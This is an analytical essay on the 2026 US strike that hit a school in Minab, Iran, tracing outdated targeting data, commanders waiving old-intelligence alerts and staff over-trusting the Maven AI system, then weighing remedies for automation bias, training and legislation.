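Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The school operated openly, and the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes colourful murals along the schoolyard walls. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers at the base, and others came from local families.

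An American analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. This account comes from a letter in which 25 senators summarised press reports. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published the letter in July.

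An official similarly told the Associated Press that the analyst's discovery didn't reach enough of the other staffs and agencies, and that the people who developed targets didn't know the building was a school. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that also describes a missed note and unconnected systems. The reporters may have shared some sources, but this is still the best-supported part of the story. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting, says a separate surveillance tool picked up the change, while the other accounts say a person did.

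The US military numbers each potential target and makes an agency or command responsible for keeping the intelligence on it up to date. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that staff added hundreds of new locations to the lists in the weeks before the attack, which left even more to review. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that analysts updated mobile and high-threat sites first. That order was sensible, but it meant that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and a fixed site's use can change in that time.

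The old intelligence came from two databases, MIDB and its planned replacement, MARS, which Straight Arrow News describes as AI-powered. A new platform may make an old record look more current without making it more accurate.

An officer who saw that the rest of the compound was in use could easily have taken this as confirmation of the whole record. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry was complex because the school sat on an active cruise-missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. If the base was active, recent intelligence about it would have been correct but would have shown nothing about the building behind the fence.

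### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. When the news reached Minab, the school's staff telephoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10.15 state media announced the closure of schools nationwide. The strike hit the school before many of the parents had arrived.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the provincial governor put the strike at about 10.45, but other evidence points to a later time. In testimony collected by Airwars (2026), a teacher who survived said that the first missile hit the school steps at around 11.16 and a second hit the building less than a minute later. One mother said the school had called her at 11. The first reports on social media appeared shortly after 11.30.

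Bloomberg's sources said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. Airwars counts at least two, while the Associated Press couldn't establish the number. The AP's analysis of satellite images shows that the attack struck at least five buildings in the compound.

Published death tolls differ:

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as CNN quotes them | 182 | 168 |
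| Letter from 25 senators | at least 175 | about 120 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, in April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | at least 157 | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | more than 150 | not given |

The prosecutor's figure of 156 dead replaced an earlier total of 168, which later seems to have been repeated as the number of children killed. The 156 were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Iran used the deaths heavily in its propaganda, so a downward revision by an Iranian official is more credible than an increase would have been. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, which is the best minimum available, and found that all 123 children were 13 or younger.

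### Bloomberg's account of the inquiry

The US military knew early on that it was probably responsible. Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* reports that the CIA at first suggested to President Trump that the missile was Iranian, but almost immediately dropped the idea. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that officers at Central Command created the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency.

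According to Hindustan Times' summary of a later Bloomberg report on the fuller inquiry, officials named several causes besides the old intelligence and images. The administration's order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to finalise the targets, and American forces struck more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. There were also fewer staff to protect civilians, and some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence.

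This would be an omission error, since the staff took the absence of a flag as a sign that the record was sound. But Bloomberg's sources spoke of "some" personnel, and the public accounts don't establish how many people had this expectation or whether any of them worked on the Minab target.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements may be true, but they don't rebut the charge against the staff. If Maven was never meant to find stale records, people who counted on it to do so were relying on a check that didn't exist. They would then have misunderstood what the software did, which good training or a clear notice on the screen could have corrected.

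After the attack became public, Palantir built tools to do roughly what the staff had expected. One of Bloomberg's sources said the tools re-review the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Building them is not an admission of fault, because Palantir may have been adding a feature that nobody had ordered before. The tools would have caught the error at Minab only if they had access to the analyst's note or to images taken after the fence went up.

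None of this shows that AI chose the school as a target. The Decoder reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence shows that the school was among them. Albergotti's sources, former military leaders, thought planners would have selected the Guard complex in advance from intelligence and satellite images. Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role. The public case against Maven is therefore that staff wrongly trusted it to catch a mistake people had made years earlier.

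### Warnings that commanders bypassed

In July CNN reported that warnings about old intelligence had appeared after all. Three sources said the Pentagon's target development platform had built-in alerts prompting staff to re-verify old records, and that senior commanders approved strikes without this check. Two of the three said the commanders skipped it for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. "It was obviously old info," one said, according to Aydogan's summary. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the report.

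The two accounts could both be true, although it seems unlikely that the lack of a flag misled staff if the record carried one. The alerts were in the databases and the platform for developing targets, so officers who saw the target in Maven may not have seen them. Different people may also have been involved, with analysts who trusted Maven passing the target to commanders who waived the warnings. Or everyone may have seen the alert and misjudged what it meant. An alert that a record is old doesn't show that the building is now a school, and an officer might have assumed that Maven would flag anything so serious separately.

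The number of warnings could also have mattered. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, suppose 500 carry a warning about old intelligence and 5 of those 500 have become schools or clinics. Each target with a warning then has a 1% chance of being civilian. An officer who has clicked past a hundred warnings may stop reading them, but waiving all 500 means accepting about five attacks on civilian buildings. If comparing a target with a recent photograph takes 20 minutes, checking all 500 would take about 167 hours, or roughly two working days for ten analysts.

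On those figures, the time saved was small compared with the risk. The senators similarly note that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The commanders' best defence is that the list kept growing and the order for a large first strike left little time once it was final. They could still have postponed strikes on the flagged buildings that had no urgent military use, because those buildings would be in the same place two days later.

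### Testing the explanations

The failure to update the database is the most firmly established cause, and probably a necessary one. Military experts told Albergotti that the target would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Linking the analyst's tool to the database in 2019 might therefore have been enough to prevent the strike. But the database failure can't fully explain the strike, because the planners had other chances to find the mistake. The fence had been visible in satellite images for about ten years, and reviewers normally look at a deliberate target again in the last day or two before a strike.

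If CNN's sources are right, the software correctly flagged the intelligence as old and commanders overrode it. Their decision would then be a needless rejection of correct advice rather than automation bias. It wouldn't be algorithm aversion either if they believed the warnings and accepted the risk. In that case they were judging how much danger to civilians a faster attack justified, and commanders can judge that badly even when they understand their software.

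The evidence for automation bias is weaker. It rests on officials' descriptions of what their colleagues expected, and people who contributed to a disaster have a motive to say they thought the computer would catch the mistake. The claim is still plausible, because earlier experiments found that people check an aid less as they come to trust it, and these staff had more targets than they could examine closely. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, this would be weak automation bias, unless someone knew about the school or the warning and followed Maven anyway.

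The headline on Albergotti's article blames humans, not AI. That fairly answers the suggestion that a machine had picked the school by itself. But automation bias is a human error, so people could be entirely to blame and still have trusted the software too much. His sources also described how the US normally chooses targets, which is less useful if commanders departed from that procedure on the day of the strike.

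Cuts to the staff who worked to reduce civilian harm removed another possible safeguard. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists the checks that American forces had adopted in recent years: several sources of intelligence, teams to advise on civilians in the area, and confirmation that a target was lawful before anyone approved the strike. About 200 people once worked on the civilian harm mission. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the administration eliminated around 90% of the mission. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign.

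Bloomberg reported that nobody on this team examined the Minab site beforehand, according to Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. Mehr is an Iranian outlet and has a stake in the story, so this detail calls for caution. Even a team of ten might have missed one building among more than 1,000 targets.

The cuts also stopped work on updating the no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office responsible, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date during his time there. The analyst's note had gone unused for years before Pete Hegseth became defence secretary. So the cuts can explain why fewer people were in a position to find the error, but not how it arose.

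The strike therefore seems most likely to have had several causes. The database was wrong, commanders waived the warning that might have led someone to check it, and some staff may have assumed that Maven was checking for them. The evidence is strongest for the database error and weakest for the assumption about Maven. Better-calibrated trust in Maven might not have saved the school if commanders were determined to waive the warnings, but staff who understood Maven's limits might have argued harder for a new check.

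### What records would settle it?

Computer logs from the days before the strike would be much better evidence than interviews after it, as the Aegis tapes were for the Vincennes. The logs would need to cover both Maven and the target-development platform, since an officer may have seen a warning in one but not the other.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Staff could open the warning or a recent image, but didn't because Maven showed no problem |
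| Knowing shortcut | A commander saw the warning on the Minab record, or signed a waiver that covered it, and approved the strike |
| Database failure | Nobody working on the target could see the warning or the 2019 note on the systems they used |

A comparison with other targets would help as well. If staff rechecked flagged targets in the older system but skipped this step in Maven, their trust in Maven probably made a difference. That trust probably didn't matter if commanders waived every warning on the list at once. Messages and training notes from before the war could show what staff believed Maven was checking, and would be more convincing than what staff say now.

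After a strike, the US military assesses the damage in up to three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the strike hit the intended target. For the Minab strike, they took less than a week and indicated that the US had hit the school. In the third, DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this stage by early July.

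An American official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the inquiry had to be run by a body unconnected to agencies that might have had a role in the strike. This explanation has some merit, since the outdated data came from the DIA. But another source said the two could have run at the same time, and suggested a less respectable motive. A third-stage assessment in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

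Central Command also restricted access to the interviews with people involved in the strike. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could read them, although the interviews might have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran avoid the same mistake.

### The UN mission's finding

An independent fact-finding mission on Iran, which reports to the UN Human Rights Council, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The finding covers the Minab strike and a second strike in Lamerd, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. According to Hindustan Times, the mission's report is not binding, but others could eventually use it to pursue cases in international courts.

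The closest thing to an American answer came earlier, in July, when a White House official told CNN that the United States "does not target civilians". This doesn't answer the mission's charge, because an attack can be indiscriminate even if no one intends to hit civilians. Lawfare assessed the strike under the legal duty to take precautions and wrote that it did "not bode well for the United States". The bypassed warnings matter too, because a commander whose own system had flagged a record for checking is harder to defend than one who had no reason to doubt it.

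Trump has questioned whether the missile was American. He told reporters in the summer that he didn't think "it was us", and suggested that images of missile fragments might be AI-generated, without offering evidence. Neither claim fits the military's early assessments.

### Demands for the report

The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official said the delay after that was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which needed further examination. In their letter of 13 July, the senators gave the Pentagon a week to brief lawmakers and send Congress the complete investigation, an unclassified version for the public and a plan to prevent similar errors. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right".

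In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The article, reprinted as The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, says the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, although a Pentagon official still called it ongoing. The elections passed without a release, and on 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

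Congress has not yet passed a law requiring the report's release, but both chambers have drafted clauses for the annual defence bill. The Senate's version would withhold some of Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon submits the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the final report to send it to the House Armed Services Committee. Those 30 days wouldn't start while the Pentagon called the investigation ongoing. The Senate's clause is stronger because the money would stay blocked during that time.

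Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that the bill was still in final negotiations in early December, so either clause could change or be dropped. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) names Jack Reed, who signed the July letter, as in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. As chair, he could call hearings on the strike even if the final bill contains neither clause.

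## Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

After the Minab strike, Palantir built a tool to look for flaws in the intelligence behind a target. But CNN's sources said commanders had already waived older warnings that served part of the same purpose. A warning helps only if staff have time to check it and a commander is willing to hold the strike while they do. Other proposals would change what the map displays, how staff check it, how they train, or what the law requires. Researchers have tested a few of these proposals, mostly on tasks much simpler than running an operations centre.

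### Showing age, sources and gaps

A map could show how old a symbol's data is by drawing a circle around everywhere the object could have gone since. For a lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour, the circle covers about 13 square kilometres after 3 minutes and about 5,000 after an hour. An officer who sees the larger circle has good reason to ask for another flight before ordering a strike. But 20 circles of that size could cover an area as large as Iceland, and he may turn them off to see the rest of the map. Fading the old symbols would clutter the map less, but wouldn't show how far each object might have moved.

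Buildings need a different warning because their use can change while their location stays the same. Commanders might find an alert harder to waive if it named the missing check, such as "nobody has compared this building with a photograph since 2014". That is a guess, but an exercise could easily test it by giving two staffs the same targets with differently worded alerts.

Some experimental evidence supports labelling each source with its reliability. In the simulated command task from 2016, pairs of volunteers were on average 2 seconds faster per target with correct labels and 3.8 seconds slower with reversed ones. If the same averages applied to a real display with a mixture of the two, the labels would save time only if at least two in three were correct, so labels that nobody updates could be worse than none.

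Smallman and St. John's table of recent changes produced the largest measured benefit, eliminating missed changes in their naval experiments. But such a table can list only changes the software has detected, so it would not have shown the drone at Port Shuaiba.

A map could shade the ground that no sensor has searched recently, to correct the belief that the picture is complete. It would need a separate layer for each kind of threat, since a radar that finds missiles may miss drones. The software would have to estimate how likely a sensor was to find something, which depends on the weather, the terrain and how well the enemy hides. If the estimate is too optimistic, the shading will make an apparently empty wood look safer than it is. Umpires could test the idea by hiding units in an exercise and asking officers, with and without the shading, how likely each area was to contain an enemy.

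### When explanations help

Software can also display its reasons, but evidence from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory weighs against doing this all the time. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 Army aviators each completed four sessions of a computer task that combined several cockpit-like jobs. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over part of the task. The display showed what the automation was doing and why in the "transparent" sessions but not in the "opaque" ones. The researchers also varied whether the aviators chose to hand over a job or the software took it over without their approval.

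Contrary to expectation, transparency increased the aviators' workload, and they became worse at multitasking and at monitoring the system. They understood the situation and anticipated what came next better with the opaque display. Having a choice about the handover helped more than seeing the reasons, because it preserved their understanding when control changed hands and their reliance on the automation became better calibrated.

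A likely explanation is that reading about the automation took attention away from the task. Each aviator tried all four combinations, so differences between people can't easily account for the results. But the aviators were doing several tasks at once in real time, and the experiment measured workload, awareness and trust. It is weaker evidence about an officer who has ten minutes to decide whether a building is a military target, because he has time to read the reasons and may need them to find a mistake.

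Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations on demand or in selected phases of a mission. In an operations centre this would reduce clutter, but staff who already trust the system may never ask for an explanation. The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" in Maven might have ignored the option to see one. When a strike could kill many people, it would be safer for the system to show the evidence automatically.

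Explanations can also raise trust more than the evidence justifies. Suppose the software gives an 80% probability that the lorry in the village is a launcher and highlights the long frame on its back. It highlights a frame in 95% of the cases where "launcher" is right and in 90% of the cases where it is wrong, because pipe lorries have long frames too. By Bayes' rule, the highlight multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability from 80% to 81%. An officer who treats the highlight as a second, equally reliable and independent report would raise it to 94%. The highlight accurately shows how the software reached its answer, but it appears almost as often when that answer is wrong.

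It would be more useful to show him information that tends to differ between right and wrong labels, such as the 0.35 score for "civilian lorry", the number of separate sources, or a source that disagrees.

It is unclear how often explanations have this effect on military users. In the aviators' experiment, transparency alone didn't significantly increase trust, though the sample of 24 may have been too small to detect a modest rise. In the experiments with Israeli personnel, more detailed information removed the preference for human intelligence over AI. The detail may have persuaded participants to accept the AI's targets, but the published summary doesn't show whether they became better at telling good targets from bad ones.

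### Checks before anyone accepts a label

Staff could record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Suppose an officer and a system each decide whether 1,000 vehicles are launchers. The officer is right 80% of the time, the system 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Officer wrong** | 180 | 20 |

The officer and the system disagree about 260 vehicles, including 80 of the 100 that the system got wrong, so the staff can find most of the mistakes by investigating about a quarter of the vehicles. If the officer sees the system's label first and accepts it in half of the cases where he would have disagreed, the staff will investigate only 40 of the mistakes.

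The method is slow, because 260 investigations at ten minutes each would take more than 43 hours, and the officer would first have to look at all 1,000 vehicles himself. A busy staff could use it for any target near civilians and for a random sample, which would also give a running estimate of the system's error rate.

Recording an answer first doesn't guarantee that people will stick to it. Everyone in the aircraft-recognition experiments, including the West Point cadets, answered before seeing the advice, and some still changed their answers to match wrong advice. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the procedure helped. A cheap trial could measure this by randomly assigning officers to see the label before or after they answer.

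The case for checking a target against a separate source rests mostly on arithmetic and on past disasters such as Minab and the Vincennes. The check can fail because sources that look separate may not be, so someone has to trace each report back to whoever observed the object.

Commanders can also assign someone to challenge the picture, much as Talbert did by playing the enemy in the hotel exercise. The challenger might ask what the map would look like if an attack were coming by a route the sensors didn't cover.

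People raised doubts on the Gaza border, on the Vincennes and at Port Shuaiba, with little apparent effect on their superiors. A challenger therefore needs some power, such as the right to order one more flight or delay a planned strike for an hour. If he uses it every day and is nearly always wrong, the commander will start to ignore him. The staff should record his objections and compare them with what happened.

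### Limits on pace

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. It argues that an operator without a few seconds to think can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that have to react at once would be exempt.

Five seconds would make little difference to the errors discussed above. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and even operators using Lavender had 20 seconds, according to disputed reports. The proposal also applies only to autonomous attacks, so it wouldn't cover an officer who approves a target from a map and passes it to a commander. It might prevent the fastest mistakes, but five seconds is too short for anyone to check a building's history.

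A limit on the number of targets would suit an operations centre better. If a staff has 100 hours of reviewers' time a day and must spend at least 15 minutes on each planned target, it can approve at most 400 targets a day. That would have been enough for an average day early in the Iran war, when American forces struck about 340 targets, but not for the first day, when they struck about 1,000. Under the limit, commanders would have had to postpone some strikes or find more reviewers.

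A 15-minute minimum review time should apply only to targets that can wait, since a compulsory delay could let a mobile missile launcher escape. Reviewers might also approve a target in one minute and leave the file open for the other 14. An exercise with planted errors would show whether they used the extra time to find mistakes.

### Training and certification

Showing operators how a system fails should make them more alert, since people make more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy seems constant. Trainers could plant an old building record, a duplicated report and a dead camera feed in an exercise, then show the staff what they missed. The trainers would also have to count how often the staff rejected good information.

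Suppose an officer reviews 100 labels, of which 10 are wrong. Before training, he catches 4 of the wrong labels and rejects 3 right ones, which leaves 9 errors. After training, he catches 8 but rejects 20 right ones, which leaves 22 errors, so his accuracy has fallen. But if accepting a wrong label does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm falls from 63 units to 40. Trainers need to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error before they can tell whether the training worked.

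Writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system. They draw this lesson from Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot. In 2016, weeks before the first fatal American accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's president, who presumably knew more about the software than most customers did, tested it and wrote that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The driver in the accident had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts.

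In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software to give more prominent alerts and to suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update came with a written summary that drivers could skip, and Tesla didn't require any training or test. American regulators opened an investigation into the update four months later. The case shows that alerts and written notices can fail. That gives some support for testing users, but it doesn't show that a test would have worked.

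Users may also need to requalify when the software changes. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other, possibly less capable ones. Maven's users may have done something similar when new language models replaced Claude. CSET's comparison of Airbus and Boeing found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The brief therefore recommends consistent design and clear notice to experienced users of any departure from it.

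CSET's recommendation on qualification concerns users' understanding, but a whole shift may need to pass a test together. Every officer on the Vincennes could have known how to read the altitude on a console, and the false report would still have spread if nobody looked. To certify a unit, examiners would give one person bad information during an exercise and see whether the others catch it. The main weaknesses are the time required and staff turnover. Testing 100,000 Maven users for one day each would take more than 400 working years, so the military might start with the people who approve targets. A unit's certificate would also be a weaker guide to its performance once half the shift had moved to other posts.

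ARI would also certify the software before the government awards a contract. The developer would have to document its tests, its training data, the known ways the software fails and its appropriate uses. The documentation could have made it clearer to staff at Central Command whether Maven checked for old intelligence. It would be of little use if only procurement officials read it, or if the military later connected the software to a database the developer had never tested.

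### What the laws and policies cover

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, a non-binding statement led by the United States, calls for training that reduces the risk of automation bias. It applies to military AI in general, so it can cover a targeting map as well as a weapon. Governments can easily endorse it because each decides for itself how much training is enough. The draft text that a UN expert group discussed in 2025 is about autonomous weapons and probably would not cover a system that recommends targets to a person.

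The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, has a similar gap. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). When the Pentagon updated the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "lays out requirements for autonomous and semi autonomous weapon systems". Maven produces a map and a list of possible targets, and a person then chooses a separate weapon, so on a narrow reading the directive covers the weapon but not Maven.

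The directive may also change. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to provide an updated directive within 90 days. A few days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the existing policy into law.

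The committee's bill goes further than the directive. It would require systems to let people intervene or shut them down, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the systems worked in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Such testing would suit the problem of couriers and disguises well, but the Arms Control Association notes that the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it isn't an attempt to slow adoption.

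Records of how a system chose a target would make a dispute like the one over Minab much easier to settle. They wouldn't prevent such a strike unless commanders took more care because they knew somebody would read them. A requirement for human judgement is weaker still if a single click satisfies it. How far these measures apply to Maven would depend on how the final law defines the systems it covers.

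Both chambers also want the Pentagon to collect reports of things that go wrong. The Senate committee's version would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House bill, which passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, includes a programme to track and fix AI problems from development through to operations, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Near misses are valuable because they include errors that people caught. But a collection of failures, like accident reports, can't show how often the systems are right. Officers also may not consider it a system failure when the software displays an old record as designed.

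Several Democratic senators have proposed their own bills. Adam Schiff's would require a named commander to retain authority over any use of force with AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. It would also require a new review after a significant change to the AI and give whistleblowers a confidential way to report misuse, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The confidential channel might help a junior analyst when nobody has acted on their warning, though probably too late to affect a decision about an urgent target. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in early December, so none of these provisions was law yet.

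### The September hearing and the case for speed

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision-support systems as a concern alongside autonomous targeting. The hearing was therefore more relevant to AI-generated operating pictures than Directive 3000.09 is.

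Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The headline of Oliverio (2026) summarises their concern: *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Calculations of review time at Maven's higher capacity support them. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the armed forces or a software company, whose representatives might have described the drawbacks of a slower process.

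Admiral Cooper has argued for speed elsewhere, but added that people remain responsible for decisions on the use of force. ARI wants tighter rules but agrees that a commander who understands the situation sooner has a real advantage, and that no human team can sort through all the data that reaches a combatant command. Cooper's point about responsibility doesn't fully answer the witnesses, because a commander can be responsible for a decision without having had the time or information to check it.

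Excessive distrust is also a risk. Staff who have just taken a course on AI failures may reject a correct warning, and CSET's brief acknowledges that bias against automation can cause harm. The aviators' experiment suggests one way to reduce this risk. When people could choose whether to hand over a task, they spent less time needlessly monitoring it afterwards. Officers might likewise trust a system more appropriately if they could decide which tasks to give it, provided they knew which ones it did badly.

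### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by how well experiments support them, from strongest to weakest.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic list of changes | Tested on naval displays, with a large benefit | The inventors ran the tests; no help with undetected objects |
| Correct labels for source reliability | Tested in a simulated command task with volunteers | Wrong labels do more harm than right ones do good |
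| Handover by choice, explanations on demand | Tested on 24 Army aviators | A cockpit task; trusting users may not ask for reasons |
| Training with system failures | Indirect, from studies of aids with varying accuracy | May increase needless rejection |
| Checks against separate sources | Past disasters and arithmetic | Separate-looking sources may share one origin |
| Recording one's own judgement first | Arithmetic; the experiments lacked a comparison group | Slow with hundreds of tracks |
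| Shading for gaps in coverage, circles for age | Plausible | Clutter, and false reassurance if the estimates are wrong |
| Challengers with power to delay, limits on daily targets | Plausible | False alarms and lost moving targets |
| Qualification, unit certification, incident reports | Plausible | Cost, turnover and incomplete reporting |
| Five-second minimum | Plausible only for very fast attacks | Far too short to check a target |

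Commanders shouldn't choose remedies by experimental support alone. A list of changes to the map has better experimental support than a check against a recent photograph, but it wouldn't have saved the school in Minab, because nothing on the map had changed. For a building that will still be there tomorrow, taking a new photograph is a small burden compared with the harm of a mistake, so it makes sense to require one without waiting for a trial. Shading and compulsory delays could make a staff's work worse in ways that are hard to foresee, so the military should test them in exercises before introducing them in every headquarters.
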